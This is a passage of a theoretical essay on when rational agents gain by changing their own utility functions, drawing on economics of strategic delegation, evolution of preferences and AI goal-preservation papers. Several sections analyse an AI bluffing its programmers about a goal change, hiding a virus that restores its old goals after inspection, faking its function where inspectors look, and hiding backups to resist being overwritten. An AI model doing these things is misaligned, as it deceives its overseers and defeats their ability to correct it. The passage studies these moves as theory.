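The agent could avoid this loss by adopting a utility function that is linear only for the risks of this negotiation. Lying about its utility function would also avoid the loss, but would leave the agent in a weaker position if the talks drag on. The agent would still fear failure as much as before, so a partner who suspects the lie could hold out for the original terms.

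### Strategic delegation

A person who cannot rewrite his utility function can hand the decision to somebody with different goals. Economists call this strategic delegation when it is done to get a better response from others. John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) developed it. In the 1987 model, the owners of two firms want only profit. Each owner first chooses how to pay a manager, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts.

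Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the rival produces q units, a firm maximises its profit by producing (12 − q)/2. When both firms do this, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now one owner gives the manager a bonus that makes each unit sold worth an extra 3 to him. He will produce (15 − q)/2 when the rival produces q. Knowing that the first firm will produce more, the rival's manager cuts back. The first firm produces 6 units and the rival 3, at a price of 3. Excluding the bonus, the first firm's profit is 18 and the rival's is 9.

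In the terms used for self-modification, U0 is profit and U1 is profit plus 3 per unit. If the agent kept U0 but its rival believed it had U1, the rival would produce 3 units, and the agent would produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. The response gain is therefore 4.25. The successor overproduces to get the bonus, which causes a conduct loss of 2.25, so the change is worth 2.

The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's choice, both choose 2.4 per unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 units, the price falls to 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52 instead of 16.

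| | Rival wants only profit | Rival has a bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Want only profit** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Adopt a bonus of 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

In the $100 split, the best reply to an aggressive partner is to stay passive. Here the bonus is worth adopting whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and both are worse off. (Fershtman and Judd's managers maximise a mixture of profit and revenue. With no costs, profit and revenue are the same, so the example uses a bonus per unit, as Vickers did. The profits of 16 and 11.52 agree with Fershtman and Judd's formulas.)

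#### When both firms gain

The result reverses if the firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. When one firm raises its price, the other can raise its own, so each owner wants a manager who will keep the price high. Suppose each firm again has no costs, and the number of units it sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both managers maximise profit, both firms charge 4 and earn 32. In equilibrium, each owner penalises the manager by about 0.55 for every unit sold, which raises prices to about 4.36 and each firm's profit to about 33.3. Even if only one firm introduces the penalty, both earn more, and the rival gains more than the firm that introduced it.

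The owners of two competing firms might want managers who are more or less aggressive than a pure profit-maximiser, depending on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd's general rule is that owners distort their managers' goals in whichever direction makes rivals act more in the owners' favour. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it wants a manager who maximises profit. Fershtman and Judd also show that when firms compete by choosing quantities, the distortion shrinks towards zero in equilibrium as the number of firms grows.

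#### Why change goals instead of fixing the output?

In the quantity example, the first owner could get the same 18 by ordering the manager to produce exactly 6 units, if the rival knew about the order. If both owners can give such orders and can predict demand, there is another equilibrium in which each orders 4 units and earns 16, which they would prefer to the outcome with bonuses. Fershtman and Judd argue that uncertainty makes the bonuses plausible. An owner who doesn't know what demand will be has reason to give the manager a goal instead of a fixed order, so that the manager can adjust output to demand.

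An agent that can rewrite itself may only need to commit to one act if it can foresee the whole situation. A new utility function is more useful when the agent's successor will have to respond to things the agent cannot predict.

But self-modification can be more dangerous than hiring a manager. An owner who hires a manager still wants profit for his own reasons, decides how to spend it, and can change the contract next year. If an agent turns itself into the manager, nobody with U0 is left to make those decisions. A successor that values selling units for its own sake might spend all its profits on selling more units in other markets. The conduct loss of 2.25 covers only this one market, so it leaves out any such spending.

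### Merging utility functions

The $80 demand and the switch to linear utility redistribute a fixed $100 between the two sides. The bonuses for output are also meant to take a share from a rival, and they reduce the two firms' combined profit, though customers benefit from the lower price. Rivals have good reason to resist such changes, either by making the same change themselves or by refusing to respond. If a change increases the total and both sides share the increase, each has reason to welcome it and to help the other confirm that it is real.

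Agents can enlarge the total in this way by merging their utility functions, so that each adopts the same weighted sum of the originals. In the alliance between the paperclip maximiser and the thumbtack maximiser, for example, each expected 150 of its favourite items instead of 100. Once both agents have the same function, they have no reason to fight or betray each other, at least until one of them changes its function again.

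Miller and colleagues see a kind of "conservation of preferences" in such coalitions. A paperclip maximiser gives up some of its weight on paperclips only because another agent increases its own. Before the merger, one agent gives paperclips a weight of 1 and the other gives them 0. Afterwards each gives them one half, so the paperclip maximiser has changed but the total weight on paperclips is still 1. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this somewhat cuts against their general conclusion about how willing agents would be to change.

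#### What the weights leave open

Equal weights do not guarantee an equal division. Suppose the allies have enough wire for 300 items, and a paperclip takes as much wire as a thumbtack. With half the weight on each, the merged function gives any mix of 300 items a score of 150, including 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If the weight on thumbtacks rises to 51%, making only thumbtacks becomes the best plan.

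Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, discusses this problem for two parties, such as two countries, that build a machine to act for both. The parties want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. Critch proves that every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. But when many policies tie for the highest sum, as in the wire example, the weights do not determine which one the machine follows. Some of these policies may leave one party worse off than if it had refused to cooperate. For example, the paperclip maximiser could have made 100 paperclips alone, so it should not join an alliance that might make none.

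Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the ties disappear. A much larger adjustment shows how this works. If the merged function is a weighted sum of the square roots of the two quantities, equal weights lead to 150 items of each kind, because the first few paperclips add more to the score than the last few thumbtacks. With a weight of 60% on paperclips, the allies would make about 208 paperclips and 92 thumbtacks. The parties can therefore settle the division by bargaining over the weights, although this particular division would leave the thumbtack maximiser with fewer than the 100 thumbtacks it could have made alone.

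#### When the parties have different beliefs

Critch's main result is that when the parties' beliefs differ, the machine must judge each party's expected utility by that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the machine observes. If the initial weights are w₁ and w₂, and the parties gave probabilities P₁ and P₂ to the observations so far, the current weights are in the ratio w₁P₁ : w₂P₂. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the ratio stays fixed.

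In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. If they tell the robot to cut the cake in half, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs.

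The shifting weights produce the second arrangement. If the initial weights are equal and the cake looks red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. A robot with fixed weights would always halve the cake if Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, and would otherwise always give the whole cake to the same person. Critch proves that any fixed weight leaves at least one of the two people expecting less than 27.

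Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet: both expect to gain, although they cannot both be right. Their expected utilities add up to 54, but one of them will get 30 and the other 0, whereas halving the cake would have given them 40 in total. So a merger can look better to everyone who joins it without increasing their total utility.

The consequences can be severe for an agent that cares about preserving U0. Suppose a merged agent starts with equal weights on two parties' goals, then makes three independent observations, each of which the first party thought 90% likely and the second 10%. The weights are then 729 to 1, and the second party's goals have almost no influence. Critch shows that the merged agent behaves exactly like a single agent that is unsure which party is right about both the facts and the goals, and that treats its observations as evidence. Nobody has broken the agreement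 or rewritten the merged agent, because the agreement included this shift from the start, much as a utility function can specify in advance what to want if a conjecture turns out to be true.

The result assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would want to learn from him before betting, and might even give up some of her weight for that information. The parties may also be tempted to lie, as in the bargaining games above. Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without an agreement so that Bob offers her a larger weight, or misstate her beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to matter more to her than they do.

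## Whether others can see the change

The gains from threats, promises and bargaining come from other agents' responses, and those agents can respond only to what they know or guess. A change that nobody else notices, such as a hidden penalty in the promise game, brings no response gain, but the agent still bears any conduct loss.

A change may be worthwhile only if others are likely enough to see it. With the demand for $80, suppose a partner who sees the demand gives the agent $80, while a partner who misses it insists on an even split, which the agent now turns down and gets nothing. If the partner sees the demand with probability s, the agent gets 80s dollars on average. It would get $50 by keeping U0, so the change is worthwhile only if s is above 62.5%.

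### Hidden contracts

Economists have studied this problem in strategic delegation. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract between an owner and a representative can act as a commitment if outsiders cannot see it. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Katz found that a hidden contract does not change the Nash equilibria if two things are common knowledge: some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a representative, and the owner and the representative have the same preferences over income and effort.

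In the duopoly, for example, if the rival cannot see the manager's bonus of 3 per unit, it goes on producing 4 units, and the manager's extra output lowers the owner's profit from 16 to 13.75. The owner is better off without the bonus, and the rival can work this out, so it expects none.

Katz adds that the two conditions typically fail. Terms that an owner includes only to motivate a representative or share risk with him may then also commit the representative as a side effect. For example, an owner who cannot watch his manager at work may have to pay him according to his sales. A rival who knows this can expect aggressive selling without reading the contract. Similarly, others might infer that an agent had changed its utility function if they knew it had a separate reason to do so.

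A hidden change can also appear to work because others already expect it. Suppose the partner in the $100 split makes the offer and believes, without evidence, that the agent will refuse less than $80. The partner offers $80, and the agent gets that amount whether it has changed its utility function or kept U0. If there is any chance that a partner will offer less, the agent does better to keep U0 and accept, so the partner has no good reason for the belief.

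Seeing a contract may not be enough if the owner can secretly replace it afterwards. A referee of the paper by Miller and colleagues raised the same difficulty about agents that rewrite themselves, noting that their utility function may have changed again by the time they act. The problem is worse for the owner, who still wants profit and would withdraw the bonus once the rival has cut its output. An agent that has really adopted U1 judges any further change by U1, so the preservation argument now gives it a reason to keep U1.

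### Preferences that spread by success

Güth and Yaari (1992) pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach to studying how preferences evolve. In these models, agents act on their preferences, but material success determines which preferences spread. Material success corresponds to U0, and the preferences that guide an agent's choices correspond to U1. Nobody has to choose the preferences deliberately, but the models still bear on self-modification because they show whether an agent that aims at something other than U0 can end up with more U0.

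According to *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), a rational agent can almost always do better by changing its utility function if others see what it is aiming at. In the paper's model, a player maximises its real payoff plus a distortion, such as concern for the other player or overconfidence. A number θ measures the distortion, and a player with θ = 0 cares only about the real payoff. Changing θ affects the player's real payoff directly, through its own actions, and indirectly, through the other player's response.

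Suppose two players choose efforts x and y, and the first gets a real payoff of (10 − 0.5y − x)x. The second player's payoff has the same form. If both maximise these payoffs, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. Now suppose the first player overestimates the return on its own effort by θ per unit, and the second player can see this. The second player reduces its effort, which helps the first.

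| θ | Response gain | Conduct loss | Net change in real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.003 | +0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.063 | +0.071 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.250 | +0.018 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 1.000 | −0.462 |

The response gain grows roughly in proportion to θ, while the conduct loss grows with θ². An unbiased player already chooses its best effort, so a slight departure from that effort barely lowers its payoff. The gain from the other player's response need not be so small, so a small enough bias makes the player better off.

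Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every family of distortions, some nonzero degree of the distortion, positive or negative, benefits a player whose opponent is unbiased. As long as more successful types become more common, the population will not end up with only players who maximise their real payoffs. They note that hiring a delegate with different preferences must therefore be profitable in almost every such game. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can visibly adjust its own utility function, so the exceptions to goal preservation are common. However, the best bias in the table is worth less than half a percent of the player's payoff.

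The theorem does not imply that a bias is good for everyone. In the example, evolution would lead both players to a bias of about 0.53, where each gets about 15.5 instead of 16. If each player's effort helped the other, with 0.5y added rather than subtracted, both would still become overconfident, but their payoffs would rise from 44.4 to 46.3.

The proof also requires that players can vary their actions smoothly and are not at the limit of what they can do. When they choose from a short list of options, a slight bias may change nothing. The method gives no clear prediction for endlessly repeated games, because they have too many equilibria. For symmetric games with a finite number of options, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that agents who care only about material payoffs do not survive in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other symmetric outcome. Mutual defection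 in the prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* identifies a more general weakness. Models of this kind typically assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. Without that restriction, evolution may no longer favour concern for others. For instance, an agent that could visibly commit to a particular act might not need new preferences.

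### Partial and hidden information

Others do not need to see preferences perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues added random errors to what players observe about each other in a game like the one above, and the population still did not converge to unbiased players. They assume that the errors have a maximum size, so a large enough reading proves that a player is biased. They report similar results when players cannot observe preferences at all in some of their meetings.

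The quality of the information may matter more than how often it arrives. For example, a few newcomers might join a population of defectors playing a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The newcomers like mutual cooperation best, but would rather defect than cooperate alone. If two of them recognise each other with certainty in one meeting out of a thousand, they get 3 each in that meeting. In every other meeting they defect and get 1, like everyone else, so on average they do slightly better than the rest of the population.

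Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that such rare but complete information can undermine a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose if it alone changed its action. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on how informative the signal is. If it is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives. Suppose newcomers look like newcomers 52% of the time and defectors look like newcomers 48% of the time. A newcomer that cooperated whenever its partner looked like a newcomer would get 0 instead of 1 in nearly half its meetings with defectors. One thorough inspection may therefore help an agent convince others that it has changed more than many vague hints would.

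When preferences are completely hidden, plain self-interest usually does best. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that self-interest is then locally stable in essentially any standard environment, provided that the society divides into many subgroups. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) concludes from the wider literature that evolution favours self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that agents with a rare new preference almost never meet each other.

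If such agents do meet more often than by chance, a hidden preference can spread. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a rare type always cooperates and meets its own kind with probability σ. It gets 3σ on average, while the defectors get about 1, so it does better if σ is above one third. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that when preferences are private, evolution favours a mixture of self-interest and a moral goal, which is to do what would have the best results if everyone did the same. The weight on the moral goal depends on how strongly agents tend to meet others of their own type.

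Sorting helps a self-modifying agent only if its partners are likely to have made the same change. This might be true of copies of one program that face the same decision. An agent that changes alone, among strangers who cannot see the change, gets none of this benefit.

### Showing and hiding a utility function

Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove what its utility function is by showing others its code. A group of agents that wanted to keep the rest private could submit their code to a program that revealed only their utility functions.

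Agents also reveal their goals by what they do. They can mislead observers by acting against their own interests, but this sets back their real goals. Miller and colleagues expect such a disguise to be especially hard for an agent that operates across light-years, because it must store its code in many places and coordinate the disguise among them. Because an agent can modify itself, its past behaviour is a less reliable guide to its goals, but others may be able to predict some of the changes, since the agent makes them to influence others.

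Visibility can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if it is unsure. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 7 to the agent, respectively.

If everyone knows that the agent is willing to lie, its statements carry no information. The attacker always raids, and the agent gets 7. If the agent has visibly made itself unable to lie, it will say so when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. This is called unravelling. The agent gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. Unravelling can affect utility functions too. If trustworthy agents can easily show theirs, others will suspect an agent that refuses.

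A reader who commented on Häggström's *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020) proposed, as a remedy, that the honest agent use a publicly visible random device to decide whether to stay silent when its castle is strong. If it stays silent in half of those cases, an attacker who hears nothing faces a one-in-three chance that the castle is strong. If that is enough doubt to make the attacker raid the fields, the agent gets 10 a quarter of the time and 7 otherwise, or 7.75 on average. The device has to be public because an agent with a strong castle would always prefer to announce it.

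### Faked and reversible changes

An agent that could pretend perfectly to have changed its utility function would avoid the conduct loss. Miller and colleagues therefore expect others to look for evidence of the change that is hard to fake, and they expect many kinds of agents to want to supply it.

In the earlier example of the paperclip machine and its worried programmers, a successful bluff was worth a million paperclips and a real change half a million. If the programmers will switch the machine off as soon as they catch it bluffing, bluffing is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 50%. If the real change were worth 900,000 paperclips, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to remove the advantage of bluffing. So inspectors can miss more fakes and still deter bluffing when the change they ask for has a small conduct loss.

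Miller and colleagues also expect many agents to adopt utility functions that others can easily verify from their code. In their story, the machine rewrites the algorithm that determines its utility function so that humans can understand it more easily, without changing the function's plain-language description. But ease of verification might favour blunt changes over narrow ones. A function that is linear only in one negotiation, or a surrogate goal active only when somebody makes a threat, has a smaller conduct loss but gives inspectors more conditions to check. A suspicious partner may therefore insist on a simpler function.

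An agent can cheat even if it really adopts the new utility function, U1. Miller and colleagues imagine that it hides a computer virus near its code, and that the virus restores the original function, U0, after some period. Anyone who inspects only the utility function before then will find U1. Once the agent has U1, it will not want to return to U0, so the virus has to restore U0 against its will.

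The successor therefore has its own reason to search for the virus, which helps the inspectors. The original agent might try to prevent a search by giving the successor a U1 that does not object to reverting, but inspectors who can read U1 could notice this. In the story, the successor does not remember planting a virus and doubts that its earlier self was clever enough to do so. But it realises that its earlier self could have given it false memories, so it uses considerable computing resources on the search. It also briefly considers destroying itself to avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser again, but decides that the risk is too low to justify this.

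These precautions make an honest change less valuable by U0 as well. The successor spends resources looking for a virus that may not exist, and potential partners trust it less because they know such a virus is possible.

### Does competition make agents alike?

Miller and colleagues argue that agents under fierce competition might abandon nearly all of their original goals and end up with almost the same utility function. They call an environment hyper-competitive if it meets four conditions:

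- Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An agent dies if it is slightly less competitive than its neighbours.
- All the agents have the same technology.
- They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

In one model, agents meet in random pairs each day and can reliably cooperate only by signalling their intentions through their utility functions. An agent gets more resources if it gives more weight to goals that influence others favourably, such as loyalty to allies, and less to its original goals. If many agents are struggling to survive, the weight on influencing others approaches 100%.

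They compare this to a classroom example in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food, then offers to end the need to eat for the 70% of people who mutilate themselves most. Because people compete to be in that 70%, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death.

Suppose the same 70% survival rate applies to the agents, everyone puts a weight of 50% on influencing others, and chance decides who survives. We can measure an agent's prospects by U0 as its remaining weight on its original goal multiplied by its chance of survival, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If one agent raises its weight on influence to 51%, it becomes certain to survive, and its prospects rise to 0.49. Others respond in the same way. When everyone is at 98%, an agent still gains by moving to 98.1%, which raises its prospects from 0.014 to 0.019. Each step improves the agent's prospects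 by U0 at the time, but together the steps leave almost no weight on the original goals. A binding limit of 50% would have kept everyone at 0.35.

A limit on changes to utility functions would be easier to enforce if those functions were visible, because others could detect an agent that broke it. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent might reveal a forbidden change only to the neighbour it wanted to influence.

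The argument for convergence also requires that agents can inspect each other's utility functions very reliably. If an agent can appear to put 99% of its weight on loyalty while caring only about paperclips, it attracts as many allies as an honest competitor and sacrifices less. Competition would then favour agents that are good at faking, and the survivors might look alike while wanting different things.

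Even if agents could inspect each other perfectly, it is unclear why all their changes should lead to the same utility function. A referee for Miller and colleagues objected that utility functions might instead diversify or keep changing for ever. Agents might also add so many special cases to their behaviour that they became less coherent. In the published paper, Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility and give reasons why it might not happen. One function may be best near a black hole and another in the space between galaxies, and a population may settle into a mixture of aggressive and passive functions, as in the $100 split.

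The evolutionary models support this doubt. In the example based on Heifetz and colleagues, the stable bias is about 0.53 when the players' efforts hurt each other and about 0.91 when they help, so the best distortion depends on the game. It also stops well short of replacing the real payoff, because the conduct loss eventually outweighs the response gain. Miller and colleagues get a more extreme result by assuming that even a slight disadvantage is fatal.

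The same referee noticed an apparent contradiction. Agents that came to share a utility function should find it easier to cooperate, and could then stop the competition that had made them alike. Miller and colleagues answer that this depends on what the function contains. Agents that all want paperclips have a common goal. If each wants its own survival, their functions have the same form but their goals conflict, and competition may continue.

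### Strong and weak orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version from a weak one. Under the strong version, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while under the weak version it need only be possible in some environment.

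Miller and colleagues apply the distinction to three classes of environment. An agent that is by far the most powerful can keep almost any goal, so the weak thesis holds. If a few others are powerful enough to matter, the agent will probably change its utility function somewhat. In a hyper-competitive environment, it may give up almost all of the function. They also expect a more intelligent agent to understand game theory better and so to make different changes. Its final goals would then depend partly on its intelligence, contrary to the strong thesis.

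Another referee for Miller and colleagues was not fully convinced that intelligence would affect the agent's utility function rather than just its behaviour. The referee who doubted convergence suggested that agents might prefer to adopt updateless decision theory, which would sometimes give them the same benefits without changing their goals. Miller and colleagues left the theory out of their paper. Adopting it would not satisfy a villain who insisted on seeing a particular utility function.

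Miller and colleagues also disagree less with earlier defences of orthogonality than it may seem. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay that defends the thesis, claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist, not that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. It concedes that an agent that wants to be an idiot might start out at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long. The agents Miller and colleagues describe are similar, except that they keep their intelligence and lose the goal.

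The essay argues against convergence on the grounds that designers and self-improving agents would try to prevent it to protect their goals. This repeats the preservation argument and has the same gap. In a hyper-competitive environment, an agent that refuses to change may die and achieve nothing as measured by U0, so it has no reason to resist each step towards the common function.

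## Why no utility function is preserved in every environment

Fierce competition can wear away almost any utility function, but it requires many rivals. A single device would be enough if it could read the agent's memory and bring about something the agent wanted once the agent had given up that utility function. We can describe such a device for nearly every utility function. The derivation below is our own. Holtman published a related conclusion, that "no agent design can be corrigible in every possible universe", but it concerns one safety property rather than utility functions in general.

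### The construction

Take any U0 that ranks some outcome above another, and call the better outcome A and the worse one B.

1. At noon, a device reads the agent's stored utility function. It brings about B if it finds U0 and A if it finds anything else.
2. Nothing the agent does after noon affects the outcome.
3. The agent knows how the device works and can replace its function before noon.
4. A realistic agent with U0 therefore compares U0(A), which it gets by changing, with U0(B), which it gets by staying as it is. U0(A) is higher, so it changes.

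For a paperclip maker, A could be a future with 101 paperclips and B a future with 100. One extra paperclip is enough to make the change worthwhile because the agent's later conduct doesn't affect the outcome, so the conduct loss is zero. If the successor's conduct did matter, the reward would have to exceed that loss, as it did when the environment delivered 150 paperclips to an agent that gave up making 100.

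The gap between A and B can also come from a threat. Suppose an agent wants a million paperclips and no more, and already has them. No reward can make it better off, but the device could still threaten to melt the paperclips.

The device violates modification independence, but it only has to read the agent's memory, not alter it. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) had already studied agents whose program the environment can read but not change, and introduced the *Simpleton Gambit*. Our device requires a smaller change than the gambit, since the agent only has to change what it wants and can still act afterwards.

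### One environment for each function, or one for all

A device that offers paperclips as a reward gives a thumbtack maker no reason to change its utility function. So the construction shows that for each utility function, some environment rewards replacing it, but that environment may differ from one function to another.

This is compatible with the weak orthogonality thesis of Miller and colleagues, which requires only that an agent can keep its goal in some environment. But any utility function that a reward can lead an agent to abandon is a counterexample to the strong thesis, which covers every environment.

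A more general device could work on many functions. It would read the agent's function at dawn and again at noon. If the function had changed, the device would bring about the outcome in its power that scored highest by the dawn function. Otherwise, it would bring about the one that scored lowest. Any agent whose dawn function scored those two outcomes differently would then have a reason to change it, provided that the difference exceeded the agent's conduct loss.

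This universal device has to understand every function it reads, whereas the simpler one only has to recognise U0. It also needs the power to produce what each agent wants. It could do nothing for an agent that cared only about the past. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven, and if heaven doesn't exist, the device has no souls to offer. (It could still lie, because the agent decides by what it expects to happen.)

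A single device can give two agents with opposite goals a reason to change their utility functions. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few as possible. The device starts with 100 paperclips, adds 50 if the first agent changes its utility function, and removes 50 if the second does.

| Number of paperclips | Second agent keeps its function | Second agent changes |
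|---|---|---|
| **First agent keeps its function** | 100 | 50 |
| **First agent changes** | 150 | 100 |

Whatever the other agent does, the first agent gets 50 more paperclips by changing its utility function, and the second gets rid of 50 by changing its own. If each agent's conduct losses are smaller than that, both change. There are still 100 paperclips, so the device has led both agents to give up their goals without making either better off.

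Both kinds of device work only if the agent can change its utility function and expects to benefit from doing so, a reader can tell whether the function has changed, and the reward is larger than what the agent loses by acting on the new function. If designers burned the function into a chip that the agent could not replace, no reward could get the agent to change it.

### Functions that no reward can dislodge

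A paperclip maker values paperclips equally whichever utility function it holds when they appear, but some functions also score the agent's own history. In general, a reward can make giving up U0 the better choice if and only if some future in which the agent chooses to give it up scores higher, by U0, than some future in which it does not. If two such futures exist, a device can offer the agent a choice between them. If they don't, every future in which the agent refuses is at least as good as every future in which it accepts, so no offer can work.

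A function that gives every outcome the same score fails this condition. An agent with such a function would have no reason to accept or refuse an offer to change it, so it might change it arbitrarily. Holtman defines an agent that breaks ties by choosing, where it can, an action that leaves its function unchanged. Under that rule, the indifferent agent would keep its function whatever anyone offered. But keeping it would matter little, since any behaviour satisfies such a function.

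The other exception is a function that values its own retention above everything on offer. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each step in which its program is the original one, is not an example, because a device can get it to give up its program briefly by offering more survival later. Suppose the agent looks ten steps ahead. If it gives up its program for one step, the device will restore the program and protect it for the other nine. If it refuses, the device will leave the program alone for one step and then delete it for nine. Accepting gives a utility of 9 and refusing gives 1, so the agent accepts.

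To be immune to rewards, a utility function has to penalise the choice to change by more than any reward could add. Suppose paperclips can contribute at most 1,000 to an agent's utility, and the agent gets another 1,001 if it never chooses to give up its function. Refusing is then worth at least 1,001, even with no paperclips, while accepting is worth at most 1,000. This works only because the value of paperclips is capped. Without a cap, a briber could offer enough paperclips to outweigh any finite bonus, just as the Bribal Cat could outbid Holtman's 10,000-point penalty.

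The wording of the bonus also matters. Suppose the agent received it only if it never lost its function *in any way*. A device could then threaten to overwrite the function at one o'clock and destroy every paperclip unless the agent changed the function itself by noon, and offer paperclips worth 1,000 if it did. The agent would lose the bonus either way, so it would change its function, because changing would be worth 1,000 and refusing would be worth 0. If the bonus depended only on the agent's own choice, the agent would refuse, and the device would have to carry out its threat.

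### Reward and force

Some utility functions are immune to rewards, so the unqualified claim that no utility function is preserved in every environment also depends on environments that change the agent by force. One such environment is enough, such as one with a device that overwrites the agent's function at noon, whatever that function is. A function is preserved only if the agent neither replaces it nor loses it, so no function is preserved in that environment. Holtman's Unstoppable Weasel, which chews through an agent's wiring, is another environment of this kind.

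Theorists who study agents that are part of their environment treat it as normal that an agent may be unable to preserve its utility function. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can modify it. Holtman's model similarly allows for world states in which no available action would preserve the agent's utility function.

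| Environment | What it needs | Functions it cannot dislodge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards replacing one particular function | A reader that recognises this function, and a sufficient reward | Every function except its target |
| Rewards replacing any function it can serve | A reader that understands every such function, and the power to satisfy it | Those that no reward can dislodge, and those it cannot understand or serve |
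| Replaces functions by force | Write access to the agent | None |

The claim about force is close to trivial. A pocket calculator would also lose its program if its wiring were damaged, and this would show nothing about rationality. The claim about rewards is more surprising, because the agent changes its own utility function and is right to do so by the standard of U0.

An agent that expects somebody to overwrite its utility function has reason to guard its memory and hide backups. These precautions would not protect U0 against a reward for changing it, because an agent that wanted the reward would remove them itself.

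### Getting the reward without giving up much

The devices described so far reward any change to the agent's utility function. An agent that still holds U0 will look for the change with the smallest conduct loss, so how much it actually changes depends on what the device checks.

#### Rewriting the code

The agent might make one of the harmless changes that Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows, such as installing faster code or halving every score. A device that compared only the text of the old and new programs would reward the agent for such a change.

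To prevent this, the device has to compare the functions themselves. If the list of outcomes is short, it can rescale both functions so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. If all the other scores then match, the two functions lead to the same choices in every gamble, and the agent hasn't really changed. But no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. The device could avoid this problem by requiring a particular new function, written in a form it specifies. It would also have to check that the agent acts on that function, because the agent could put U1 where the device looks and keep acting on a copy of U0 stored elsewhere.

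Two utility functions can differ without changing what the agent does. Holtman calls a new function "materially different" if it leads the successor to act in ways that no longer maximise the original. After the button press in the car factory, a petrol car scores −2 and an electric car scores 1. Holtman's agent was indifferent to raising the petrol car's score to 0.5, because electric cars would still score higher, but it refused to raise it to 1 or more.

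A difference between two utility functions can matter in some circumstances and not in others. Before the button press, a petrol car scores 2, so raising the score of an electric car from 1 to 1.9 doesn't change what the factory builds while it can make ten of either. Suppose a better assembly line could build 12 electric cars in the same time. They would score 12 under the original function and 22.8 under the altered one, compared with 20 for ten petrol cars, so the factory would switch to electric cars only under the altered function. A device that tests the successor only in its present surroundings would not detect the difference.

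#### Choosing the smallest change

Suppose the device limits how much weight the new function can put on paperclips, with the rest going to thumbtacks. The agent has enough wire for 300 items. The number of paperclips its successor makes depends on whether the function adds up the weighted quantities or, as in the earlier merged function, their square roots.

| Weight on paperclips | Paperclips made, plain sum | Paperclips made, square roots |
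|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 300 |
| 90% | 300 | 296 |
| 60% | 300 | 208 |
| 40% | 0 | 92 |
| 10% | 0 | 4 |

If the limit is 60%, the agent can choose the plain sum and lose nothing, because its successor will still make only paperclips. If the limit is 40%, the agent will prefer the square roots. It might do much better with a function of another shape, such as one that puts 90% of the weight on there being at least one thumbtack and 10% on the share of the wire that goes into paperclips. Its successor would then make one thumbtack and 299 paperclips.

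The weights therefore provide little information unless the device also controls the shape of the function. The device would do better to simulate the successor in a range of situations and count what it makes. If the device required the successor to make at most 100 paperclips, the conduct loss would be at least 200, and the reward would have to exceed that loss.

A change can also be small because it is brief. The agent could hold U1 only while the device reads its utility function and then return to U0, for instance with a hidden virus of the kind Miller and colleagues describe. The device can guard against this by reading the function repeatedly and delivering the reward in small amounts for as long as it finds U1.

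#### Building a helper first

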